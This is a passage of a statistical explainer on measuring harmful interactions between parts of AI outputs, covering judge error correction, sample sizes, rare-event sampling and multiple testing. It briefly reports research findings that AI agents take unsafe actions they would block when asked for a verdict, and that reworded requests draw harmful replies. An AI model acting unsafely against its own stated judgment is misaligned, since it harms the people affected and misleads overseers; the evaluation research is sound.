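Simulated users, AI models playing the part of a person, avoid the ethical problem but don't behave quite like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative, and pushed back less when something went wrong. They might therefore follow both recommendations more often than people would, which would exaggerate the joint risk. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9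 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

Simulated users can also bring back the confounding that randomisation removes. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may start to play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and someone less active with the other coach. The simulated users in the two groups would then be different kinds of people despite starting from the same description, so a difference in their reactions may not be due to the coach. Similarly, an answer that recommends two strong cleaners might lead the model to play someone who cleans more aggressively.

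Lin and colleagues test for this by asking about something the experiment could not have changed, such as the user's race or a long-held belief. If the replies differ between conditions by more than chance, the simulated people differ in more than the condition they were assigned. Adding details relevant to the experiment to the starting description reduced the problem. Less relevant details had inconsistent effects and sometimes made it worse.

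### How judge error changes the contrast

Suppose an AI judge reads each answer with an account of what the reader did next, and decides whether harm occurred. Its *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of harmless cases that it passes. The judge flags a share Se of the truly harmful cases and, by mistake, a share 1 − Sp of the rest. If the true risk is r, the measured risk is therefore

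Se · r + (1 − Sp)(1 − r) = (Se + Sp − 1) · r + (1 − Sp)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the same equation for a judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect. If the judge is equally accurate on all four versions, the term 1 − Sp enters the contrast twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so it disappears:

measured contrast = (Se + Sp − 1) · true contrast

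With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the multiplier is 0.88, so the true contrast of 1.6 points shrinks to 1.41. That difference would rarely change a decision.

The result is very different if the judge misses harm mainly in joint outputs. A judge that doesn't know the two cleaners react may catch only 30% of the harm in those outputs, even if it still catches 90% in the other versions.

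| Products recommended | True risk | Measured, equal accuracy | Measured, sensitivity 0.30 for joint outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10% | 2.09% | 2.09% |
| Bleach cleaner only | 0.30% | 2.26% | 2.26% |
| Ammonia cleaner only | 0.20% | 2.18% | 2.18% |
| Both | 2.00% | 3.76% | 2.56% |
| Interaction contrast | 1.60 points | 1.41 points | 0.21 points |

*Invented rates.*

The judge's low sensitivity for joint outputs hides most of the interaction. If that sensitivity fell below about 0.20, the pair would even appear sub-additive. This is a realistic concern because, in the earlier experiments on harmless parts, many models missed dangers that arose only from a combination.

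A judge can also flag too many harmless outputs. If it flags 3% of harmless joint outputs instead of 2%, perhaps because two chemicals in one answer look alarming, the measured contrast rises by about 1 percentage point. A pair with no interaction would then appear to have a large one. When harm is rare, almost every output is harmless, so a small change in specificity has a large effect on the contrast.

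A judge's errors distort ratios even when it is equally accurate on every version. False alarms raise the measured background risk from 0.10% to 2.09%, and RERI, which is the contrast divided by that background, falls from 16 to 0.67. This is another reason to prefer the contrast for AI outputs.

### Correcting for judge error

The simplest correction reverses the equation. Lee and colleagues use the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which comes from medical screening:

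corrected risk = (measured risk + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The analyst estimates Se and Sp from a *calibration set*, cases that both people and the judge have assessed. In the table's third column, dividing 1.41 by 0.88 restores the true contrast of 1.6. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the calibration set and the test.

Using one pair of error rates for all four versions would not help with the blind judge, because dividing 0.21 by 0.88 gives only 0.24. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that shared error rates can even reverse a comparison. In one test, the language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Correcting with shared error rates made Gemma appear 33 points less accurate,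 with an interval from −49 to −19. Using separate error rates for the two models gave an interval from −64 to +53, which includes the true difference but is too wide to be useful.

A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the rate that people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts that rate by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate in the full data and its rate in the sample. If the judge is poor, the fraction falls towards zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly favoured Gemma, but its estimate of 14.9 points was still too high.

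Fiedler compares models, but the same problem arises when comparing the four versions of an answer. An analyst should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each version, particularly the joint one, and report how much they differ. The calibration set for the joint version can include extra harmful cases, because the Rogan–Gladen estimator does not require harm to be equally common in the calibration and test sets. The added cases must be about as hard to recognise as real ones, or the judge's sensitivity will look better than it is. PPI++ instead needs a labelled sample that represents the outputs under test. If 2% of joint answers are harmful, a random sample of 500 would contain only about ten harmful ones.

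Calibrating the judge separately for each version adds uncertainty. If people check 500 harmless cases per version, uncertainty about specificity alone gives the corrected contrast a standard error of about 1.4 points, nearly as large as the 1.6 points in the example. Using one specificity estimate for all four versions would cancel this error, but the analyst would have to assume that the judge raises false alarms equally often on each.

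When harm is rare, it may be easier for people to check every case that the judge flags, which here is only 2% to 4% of the total. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the harms that the judge missed. With the blind judge, the measured contrast would still be only 0.24 points, so people also need to check some of the joint outputs that the judge passed.

### When the average hides opposite interactions

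A contrast of zero can hide opposite interactions in different kinds of request, just as it can in different people. In another invented example, the components are "spray the tiles with bleach" and "rinse everything down with plenty of water". Half of the requests come from people who are about to use an ammonia cleaner on the same tiles. For them, the bleach is dangerous without the rinse and safe with it, so the contrast is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. The other half come from people who have left an acidic limescale remover in the shower tray. The bleach is safe while it stays on the tiles, but the rinse washes it into the acid, which releases chlorine. Their contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The average contrast is zero even though the two instructions interact for every person.

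Analysts can look for this by comparing the contrasts for individual requests. One yes-or-no verdict per version is too noisy, since chance alone could put a request's contrast anywhere from −2 to 2. It is better to collect several verdicts on each version and split them in half, preferably with different judges for each half. If requests with high contrasts in one half tend to have high contrasts in the other, the differences are probably real. Analysts can also name likely subgroups before the experiment, such as people who mention another cleaner.

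### SameFact: opposite interactions in different models

Two factorial studies from 2026 show how such experiments work in practice, although both vary a model's input rather than parts of its output.

For *SameFact* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an AI agent is about to take an action, such as sending data to a recipient. The two situations in each pair differ only in one fact, which determines whether the action is safe. The outcome is the agent's sensitivity to that fact, defined as how much more often, in percentage points, the agent takes the action when it is safe than when it is unsafe.

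The experiment varied whether the prompt presented the choice as a "checkpoint", a single decision with no later turn, or as the natural next step of the task. It also varied whether the agent could choose a different action besides taking the given one or stopping. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the other actions raised sensitivity by 8.3 points at a checkpoint (from 32.8 to 41.1) and by 32.4 points in the natural version (from 9.7 to 42.1). The interaction is 8.3 − 32.4 = −24.1 points.

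| Model | Checkpoint: action or stop | Checkpoint: any action | Natural: action or stop | Natural: any action | Interaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 | 12.1 (7.4 to 16.8) |
| Mistral | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 | 28.0 (22.8 to 33.4) |
| Gemma | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 | 18.9 (14.3 to 23.6) |
| GLM | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 13.4 (9.1 to 17.9) |
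| DeepSeek | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 | −24.1 (−27.9 to −20.4) |
| MiniMax | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 | 16.1 (10.4 to 21.6) |

*Sensitivity to the safety fact, in percentage points.*

The interaction averages 10.7 points across the six models, but that figure is far from DeepSeek's own. The confidence intervals come from a cluster bootstrap that resampled whole pairs of situations. Because many situations came from the same templates, Chen, Zhang and colleagues also resampled whole template families, and the differences between models remained highly significant.

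Each sensitivity is already a difference between a safe and an unsafe situation, so these interactions are three-way contrasts of the safety fact, the framing and the available actions, not contrasts in the risk of harm. The checkpoint version also made several changes at once, including telling the agent that no tool would run, so the experiment can't show which part of the wording mattered.

*SameFact* reports that when GLM-4.7-Flash was asked for a verdict on the unsafe actions, its verdict was to block them 59.4% of the time. When it could choose its own next step, it took the unsafe action 98.3% of the time. If the recipient of an output is another AI agent, researchers should therefore measure harm by what the agent does instead of relying on its verdict.

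### Code prompts: a three-way interaction that includes the pairs

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of instruction in requests for code: an output format (none, JSON or XML), a persona (none, a developer or a senior expert) and a level of urgency (none, moderate or extreme). Five OpenAI models attempted 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations. The study measured the share of problems for which the code passed every test, which is a measure of reliability rather than safety.

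For GPT-4o-mini, 73.8% of the solutions passed with no added instructions. Adding up the separate effects of JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency predicts 85.4%, but with all three the rate was 73.2%. Jadhav and colleagues report the difference, −12.2 points, as a "three-way interaction". Their formula is

Y(all three) − [Y(none) + the three separate effects]

where Y is the pass rate. This is the total interaction described earlier, which mixes the true three-way contrast with the interactions of all three pairs. If JSON and urgency interfered only with each other, the formula would still give a negative "three-way interaction", even though the persona played no part. The experiment included the conditions with two instructions, so its data could separate these terms.

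The combination left GPT-4o-mini's pass rate almost unchanged, at 73.2% compared with 73.8% without instructions. Separately, each instruction helped or made little difference, but those gains disappeared when the instructions were combined. The effect of an instruction "alone" also needs a definition, because it can mean its effect with no other instructions or its average effect across them. JSON raised the pass rate from 73.8% to 79.3% with no other instructions, but lowered it from 78.1% to 75.4% when averaged over all personas and levels of urgency.

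The average interaction across the eight combinations of three instructions was −7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and −4.2 for GPT-4o, but +1.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and +1.3 for GPT-4.1. JSON caused larger interactions than XML in GPT-4o-mini. Jadhav and colleagues conclude the same about the GPT-4o family as a whole, but their figures for GPT-4o show the reverse, with averages of about −1.1 for JSON and −7.3 for XML. Part of the XML result may be a ceiling effect, because the additive prediction was as high as 94.5% and no model's pass rate exceeded 91.5% in any condition.

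The study reports no confidence intervals for the interactions. Its significance tests compare pairs of conditions, such as GPT-4o-mini's best single instruction and its worst combination, but do not test whether the effects are additive. All eight combinations also share one baseline, which the formula counts twice because each separate effect is a difference from that baseline. If GPT-4o-mini had solved five more of the 164 problems without any instructions, its average interaction would have shrunk from −7.6 to about −1.5 points. Its eight negative interactions are therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. Resampling whole problems and recalculating the interaction each time would show how much of it could be due to chance.

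Prompt length is another possible explanation, as Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge, because each added instruction makes the prompt longer. Replacing each omitted instruction with neutral text of the same length would test this.

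## How many observations does it take?

With the invented cleaning rates, detecting the interaction takes about 785 responses per version if the joint risk is 2.0%, but about 86,000 if it is 0.5%. Detecting it from logs takes far more responses, because few of them contain both components.

### The variance of the contrast

Each response either leads to harm or doesn't. If the risk is r, the harm rate among n independent responses has a variance of r(1 − r)/n. The interaction contrast adds two of these rates and subtracts the other two. The variances of independent quantities add up even when the quantities are subtracted, so the variance of the contrast is

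r00(1 − r00)/n00 + r10(1 − r10)/n10 + r01(1 − r01)/n01 + r11(1 − r11)/n11

Its square root is the standard error. An experiment has 80% *power* if it would detect a true effect 80% of the time. For a test at the 5% level, the true contrast must then be about 2.80 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to pass the test, and another 0.84 to pass it in 80% of experiments. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.85 (before rounding), so with four cells of equal size

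n per cell = 7.85 × Σ r(1 − r) / contrast²

*Power and Sample Size Calculations* (VanderWeele, 2023) gives the same formula for comparing two groups, but with two variances in the sum instead of four.

When the joint risk is 2.0%, the sum is 0.0256 and the contrast is 0.016, so each cell needs 785 responses, or about 3,140 in total. When the joint risk is 0.5%, the sum falls to 0.0110, but the contrast is 16 times smaller and its square is 256 times smaller, so each cell needs about 86,000 responses.

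By comparison, detecting the effect of the bleach recommendation alone (0.3% versus 0.1%) takes about 7,800 responses in each of two groups. A strong interaction can therefore be easier to detect than either component's separate effect.

### When harms are too few for the formula

The formula assumes that the estimated contrast follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when the expected number of harms in any cell is below about five. With 785 responses per cell, the expected numbers are 0.8 with neither product, 2.4 with bleach, 1.6 with ammonia and 15.7 with both, so 785 is only a rough guide. It would take 5,000 responses in the "neither" cell to bring its expected number of harms to five.

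The approximation fails completely in a cell with no harms, because the estimated variance is then zero, as if the risk were known exactly. In experiments of this size, the "neither" cell would have no harms 46% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals based on this approximation can be too narrow even when the outcome is common. In the paper's simulations, where the true success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained it only 92.5% of the time.

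For a single risk, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is also valid but tends to be wider than necessary. The Bayesian method extends easily to the contrast. If a cell has s harms among n responses, and every risk from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, its risk then has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. The analyst draws one risk at random from each cell's distribution, calculates the contrast, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, and the share above zero estimates the probability that the pair is super-additive.

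Treating all risks as equally plausible inflates the estimates when harm is rare, because it adds the equivalent of one harm to every cell. These additions cancel out of the average contrast when the four cells are the same size, but not in a log with unequal cells. A cell of 100 joint outputs with no harms would get an average estimated risk of about 1%, all of it from the starting assumption. A starting distribution concentrated on low risks avoids this, but the analyst should choose it before seeing the data.

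### When an interaction needs 16 times the sample

A well-known rule holds that detecting an interaction takes 16 times as much data as detecting a main effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) derives it in two steps.

1. A main effect compares two halves of the data, while an interaction combines four quarters. If the variance is similar in every cell, the interaction has twice the standard error.
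2. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, it is four times smaller relative to its standard error. Required sample size grows with the square of that ratio, so it is 16 times as large.

The second step assumes a size for the interaction, and Gelman's 2023 follow-up shows how the factor changes with that size. If a treatment has an effect of 15 in one group and 25 in another, the main effect is 20, the interaction is 10, and the factor is 16. With effects of 10 and 30, the interaction equals the main effect and the factor is 4, which is also VanderWeele's rule of thumb. With effects of 0 and 40, the interaction and the main effect require the same amount of data.

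That last case motivates this subject, because a component that is harmless without its partner has no effect in half of the experiment. The rule of 16 greatly overestimates the factor for such pairs. In the bathroom example with a joint risk of 2.0%, the main effect of the bleach recommendation is 1.0 point and the interaction is 1.6 points, so the factor is about 1.6. But with a joint risk of 0.5%, the main effect is 0.25 points and the interaction is 0.1 points, so the factor is 25.

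Changing the definition of the interaction does not change these numbers. Walwyn and colleagues explain that Yates halved the contrast partly to give it the same standard error as a main effect. But this also halves the effect to be detected, so the experiment must be just as large.

*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types, according to whether the second factor reverses, removes or only weakens the effect of the first, and gives sample sizes for each. This is more careful than multiplying the sample size by the same number for every interaction.

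An experiment that is too small also exaggerates the interactions it detects. Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for a main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large, and that the significant estimates average more than three times the true value. The exaggeration can be larger in the bathroom example. Suppose a developer plans for a contrast of 1.6 points and tests 785 responses per version, but the true contrast is 0.1. The standard error is about 0.37 points, so an estimate has to reach roughly 0.73 to be significant. Any significant positive estimate would therefore be at least about seven times the true value.

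### The cost of an imperfect judge

These numbers apply to a judge that never makes a mistake. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 shrinks the contrast, as described earlier, and its false alarms add variance to every cell.

| What the experiment should detect | True difference | Responses per cell, perfect judge | Responses per cell, imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction, joint risk 2.0% | 1.6 points | 785 | 4,000 |
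| Bleach recommendation alone | 0.2 points | 7,800 | 108,000 |
| Interaction, joint risk 0.5% | 0.1 points | 86,000 | 890,000 |

*Invented rates, 80% power, 5% level. The judge is equally accurate in every cell.*

False alarms account for most of the extra responses needed. If the judge missed 10% of harms but never flagged a harmless response, the number needed per version would rise only from 785 to about 870. A developer could come close to this by having people check every flagged response. With 870 responses per version, they would have about 90 to check, and these checks would replace some 12,000 additional model responses. This assumes that the people make no mistakes. The table also treats the judge's error rates as known, and estimating them adds uncertainty.

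### New requests and repeated samples

A developer can easily reach 785 responses by repeating the same few questions. Repeated answers to one request, or repeated verdicts on one answer, are easy to collect but usually less useful than answers to new requests.

The *design effect* measures the loss. If each request contributes m results, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same request, the variance is larger than for independent results by a factor of

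1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose an experiment measures the contrast five times on each of 157 requests, giving 785 contrasts in total. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 785 contrasts give about as much information as 262 independent ones. Each additional repeat adds less information, and no number of repeats on 157 requests can give more than 157 / 0.5 = 314 independent contrasts would.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this loss on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, a model's score varied between random draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The 95% confidence intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51%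 of the time. Resampling whole templates, as in the cluster bootstrap described earlier, raised this to 85%, still short of 95% because ten templates provide little information about how much templates differ.

Qiu estimated ρ from a small pilot of 15 other questions and used it to widen the intervals, which brought their coverage close to 95%. The loss also depends on the kind of source. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks from 12 code repositories, tasks from the same repository had a typical correlation of only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

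Small changes in a request's wording can also have a large effect on risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to trick the models. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. A developer who tested only the original wording would almost certainly have seen no harmful replies, even in thousands of answers.

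Repeats are still useful for finding harms that a model produces only occasionally. When Angell and colleagues took only Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

A fixed budget should usually go to new requests before repeated judge calls. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows mathematically that testing more items reduces the variance due to differences between items, while repeated calls to a judge reduce only the noise in its verdicts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

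Some repeats may still be worth running if the developer chooses them well. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 outputs between new coding tasks and repeated runs. Their intervals were typically 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling, which would need about twice as much data to match them.

### Joint outputs are scarce in logs

A developer running an experiment can choose how many responses contain both components, but in a log that number depends on how often the components occur together. If each component appears independently in 1% of responses, both appear in 0.01%, or about 100 responses in a million. If the risk of harm is 2% when both are present, about two of those 100 responses will cause harm.

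The joint cell contributes more than 99% of the variance of the contrast, so the other 999,900 responses hardly improve the precision of the estimate. By the variance formula, reaching 80% power would require about six million responses if the joint risk were 2.0%, and about 390 million if it were 0.5%. If each component appeared in 0.1% of responses, a million responses would contain just one joint output, and both figures would be about 100 times as large. An analysis of a smaller log would often miss a real interaction, as Ω does with half a dozen reports.

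Components on the same topic usually occur together more often than independence predicts. Suppose that 2% of all requests are about cleaning, and that each answer to them has a 50% chance of recommending bleach and an independent 50% chance of recommending ammonia. Each component still appears in 1% of all responses, but a million responses now contain about 5,000 joint outputs instead of 100. The analyst should therefore count joint outputs before planning a study. This count doesn't require judging whether any of them are harmful.

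Even very large medical databases can have the same scarcity. *Studying additive interaction in a healthcare database* examined whether anti-inflammatory painkillers raise the risk of a heart attack more in people with existing heart problems. Too few patients in the database may have been taking the drugs at the relevant time, and some intervals were too wide to settle the question. The study recommends calling such results inconclusive, because a wide interval around zero is not evidence that the risks add.

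### What zero harms rule out

If an analyst finds no harm in n independent joint outputs, they can be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. If the risk is r, the chance of finding no harm is (1 − r)^n, which equals 5% when r is approximately 3/n.

For 100 joint outputs, the limit is 3%, so the true risk could still be 2%, five times the additive prediction of 0.4%. If it were 2%, 100 outputs would contain no harm 13% of the time.

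Showing that the joint risk is no higher than 0.4% would take about 750 joint outputs with no harms. But if the two risks added, 750 outputs would produce three harms on average, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. A sample with no harms is therefore a realistic way to show that a pair is no worse than additive only if the pair's risk is well below the additive prediction. Otherwise the analyst needs a larger sample in which some harms occur.

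The rule also assumes that the judge catches every harm. In the earlier example, the judge lacked the information that the two cleaners react, and its sensitivity for joint outputs was only 0.30. At that sensitivity, the limit is 3/(0.30 × n), so a hundred outputs without a flag would rule out only risks above 10%.

### Ways to need less data

Using the same requests for all four versions is the most obvious way to reduce the number needed. Even if this had no effect on the variance, 785 requests would replace 3,140. It can also reduce the variance, because a request that leads to harm in every version contributes zero to the contrast. In the best case, where each request contributes either 0 or 1, the number of requests falls from 785 to about 480 for a joint risk of 2.0%, and from 86,000 to about 7,800 for 0.5%. However, the four answers must match closely apart from the components, and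 random errors by the judge do not cancel, so the actual reduction will be smaller.

*Unequal cells* put more responses where the variance is largest. For the rates with a joint risk of 2.0%, the best division gives about half the responses to the joint version and reduces the total from 3,140 to about 2,250. But the developer has to guess the risks in advance, and the "neither" cell shrinks to about 260 responses, with only 0.3 expected harms. The imperfect judge's false alarms make the variances more similar, which reduces the saving to less than 2%.

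In a log, the analyst can judge every joint output but only a random sample of the rest. In the log of six million responses, judging the 600 or so joint outputs and 6,000 responses from each of the other three cells, under 19,000 in total, would give nearly the same precision as judging everything. A classifier must still search the full log for the components, and the analyst must reweight the cells to estimate the overall rate of harm.

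A *case-only* design uses only the harmful outputs. VanderWeele and Knol explain that if two exposures are independent in the population, the odds ratio between them among the harmed cases equals the multiplicative ratio. But the design cannot measure the interaction contrast, and the independence assumption often fails for model outputs. The log in the earlier worked example had 980, 30, 20 and 4 harms in its four cells, which gives a case-only estimate of 980 × 4 / (30 × 20) = 6.5. This is about twice the true multiplicative ratio of 3.3, because the log contained about twice as many joint outputs as expected under independence.

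Stopping early can save data when an interaction is large. A developer might test the results after each fifth of the planned sample and stop as soon as they are significant. Using the usual 5% threshold at all five tests would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. A threshold of about 1.6% at each test keeps that chance at 5%, but the maximum sample must then be about 23% larger to keep 80% power. Experiments that stop early tend to overestimate the contrast, because an estimate that is high by chance is more likely to trigger a stop.

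Finally, the developer can choose a more common or more detailed outcome. VanderWeele lists both options but warns that they can cause problems. If the outcome were "the reader plans to use both products in one session" and all four rates were ten times as high, about 67 responses per cell would be enough instead of 785. But the interaction for plans to use both products may differ from the interaction for injuries. Grades from 1 to 5 keep more information than a yes or no, but the contrast then depends on how the grades are spaced.

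### Sampling rare outputs more efficiently

When a model produces a harm very rarely, measuring how often it occurs takes a lot of compute, even if each repeat takes little. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that measuring a probability of one in 100,000 may take about a million ordinary samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities as low as one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is not feasible.

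Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. An answer that is 100 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original counts as one hundredth of an answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

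Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They pause many answers partway through and group them by how likely they seem to end in harm. They then continue more copies of the answers that seem likely to end in harm and fewer of the rest. Each copy carries a share of the original answer's probability, so the final estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor, but poor grouping does little to reduce the sampling needed. Both methods need access to the model's internals, and both depend on a judge or scoring model to recognise harm.

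These studies estimate the risk of whole answers, not of interactions between their parts. A developer could adapt the methods by treating a recommendation of both cleaners in one answer as the rare event and estimating how often it occurs. This would help estimate how many people receive the pair, but measuring r11 would still require judging what happens when they do.

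## How can many combinations be searched without too many false alarms?

An analyst who tests every pair of components at the usual 5% threshold can get tens of thousands of false alarms. The analyst can reduce that number by using a stricter threshold, testing fewer pairs, or retesting the flagged pairs on new data.

A catalogue of 500 component types contains 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million triples. Testing each pair for ten categories of harm takes 1,247,500 tests. If nothing interacted, about 62,000 of them would still look significant at the 5% level. If 100 of the tests involved real interactions and the search detected 80 of those, about one significant result in 780 would be real.

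The pair in the earlier invented log had four harms in 200 joint responses, where the additive rule predicted 0.81. Chance alone would produce four or more harms about 1% of the time. That might be convincing if we had tested only one pair, but if all 1,247,500 tests had the same expected count, chance would produce about 12,000 results at least as extreme.

### Three ways to correct for many tests

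The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 1,247,500, or about 4 in 100 million. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole search at or below 5%. The limit follows from the union bound, so it holds even when tests share data. The tests here do share data, because every pair that includes the bleach cleaner uses many of the same bleach-only responses.

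The correction makes analysts miss many real interactions. The pair in the log would need ten harms instead of four to count as a signal. In an experiment with the original cleaning rates, 80% power would require about 4,000 responses per version instead of 785. That is only five times as many responses for over a million times as many tests, so a developer who can easily generate responses might accept the increase. But an analyst working from a log cannot generate more joint outputs.

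The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among all signals raised. It uses p-values, the chances of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if there is no interaction.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit, equal to its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its limit.
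4. Count that one and all smaller ones as signals.

This invented list has ten tests, so the limits rise in steps of 0.005.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Bonferroni (0.005) | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | signal | signal |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | signal | signal |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | no | signal |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | no | signal |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | no | signal |
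| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | no | no |

The fourth p-value is above its own limit but still counts, because the fifth is below its limit. Without any correction, the sixth would count too.

If the full search produced 1,000 signals, the threshold would be about 4 in 100,000, a thousand times as lenient as Bonferroni's, and the analyst would expect no more than about 50 of them to be false. The standard guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or related in certain positive ways. A version that works for any kind of dependence is about 15 times stricter for a search of this size.

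Even if only 5% of all signals are false alarms, the share can be much higher among the signals that matter most. If 950 of the signals concerned upset stomachs and 50 concerned poisoning, most of the false alarms could be among the poisoning signals. Running the procedure separately for each category of harm avoids this.

*Empirical Bayes* methods instead estimate how likely each signal is to be false. Ω shrinks every pair towards zero with a strength fixed in advance, whereas these methods estimate that strength from all the pairs together. *Propensity score‐adjusted three‐component mixture model for drug‐drug interaction data mining* sorts combinations of two drugs and an adverse event into three groups: those with no risk, those with about as many reports as expected, and those with more. It estimates the size and spread of the groups from the data. The *local false discovery rate* of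 a combination is the probability that it belongs to the middle group, given its counts.

The probability that the pair with four harms is a false alarm depends on how common interactions are among all the pairs. To simplify, suppose that every interacting pair has five times the harm that the additive rule predicts. Four harms are then about 24 times as likely for an interacting pair as for one that follows the additive rule. The probability of a false alarm is about 27% if one pair in ten interacts, and about 98% if one in 1,000 does.

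These probabilities depend on the accuracy of the model used to calculate them. If users' requests confound many pairs in the log, the method may overestimate how common interactions are and flag pairs too readily. None of the three corrections removes confounding, because an association produced by confounding can still have a tiny p-value.

### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

Investigating a pair may be worthwhile even if there is a 98% chance that it is a false alarm. If missing a real interaction is 1,000 times as bad as investigating a harmless pair, the developer should investigate any pair with more than about a 0.1% probability of a real interaction. The pair with four harms has a probability of about 2.4%, so the developer should investigate it, even though a Bonferroni correction would have ruled it out.

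The same argument does not justify investigating every signal. If a reviewer needs half an hour per signal, 62,000 signals would take about 17 years of full-time work. A developer without that much reviewer time has to rank the signals, preferably by multiplying the probability that the interaction is real by the number of people it would harm and the severity of the harm. False alarms also do more harm if the developer blocks flagged pairs automatically, because users then lose harmless advice. A lenient threshold therefore makes most sense when a signal leads only to another test.

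### What large searches for drug pairs have produced

Drug surveillance shows how much the number of signals depends on the rule. *Verification of the "Upward Variation in the Reporting Odds Ratio Scores"* (Noguchi, Yoshizawa and colleagues, 2021) applied several rules to 3,924 drug pairs from Japanese reports, each with at least one report of Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. All the rules except Ω compare the reporting odds ratio (ROR) of the pair with the ROR of each drug alone.

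| Rule for a signal | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| Pair's ROR above the larger single-drug ROR | 2,112 |
| Pair's ROR more than twice the larger single-drug ROR | 1,758 |
| Lower limit of Ω above zero | 712 |
| Pair's ROR interval entirely above both single-drug intervals | 637 |
| Same rule, after adding half a report to every cell | 1,239 |

*The ROR rules also require the lower end of the pair's interval to be above 1.*

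The strictest ROR rule could not give a result for 1,160 pairs because they had an empty cell. Adding half a report to each cell fixed this but nearly doubled the number of signals. Ω and the strictest ROR rule flagged similar numbers of pairs, but only 392 pairs were flagged by both. None of the rules adjusts for the number of pairs tested.

Nobody knows which of the 3,924 pairs truly interact. Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi (2020), in *Subset Analysis for Screening Drug–Drug Interaction Signal Using Pharmacovigilance Database*, made a "hypothetical" answer key from the 923 pairs that three other formulas all flagged. Of the pairs Ω flagged, 76% were in the key, and Ω found 58% of the key's 923 pairs. Like the accuracy figures discussed earlier, these percentages measure agreement between formulas that use the same reports.

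Their study is more informative about a simple way to reduce the number of signals. In a subset analysis, the analyst looks only at reports that list one drug and checks whether adding the other raises the odds of the event. Earlier researchers counted a signal if the odds rose in either drug's subset, which flagged 1,793 pairs. Requiring a rise in both subsets reduced the number to 909 without losing any of the 542 pairs that matched the answer key.

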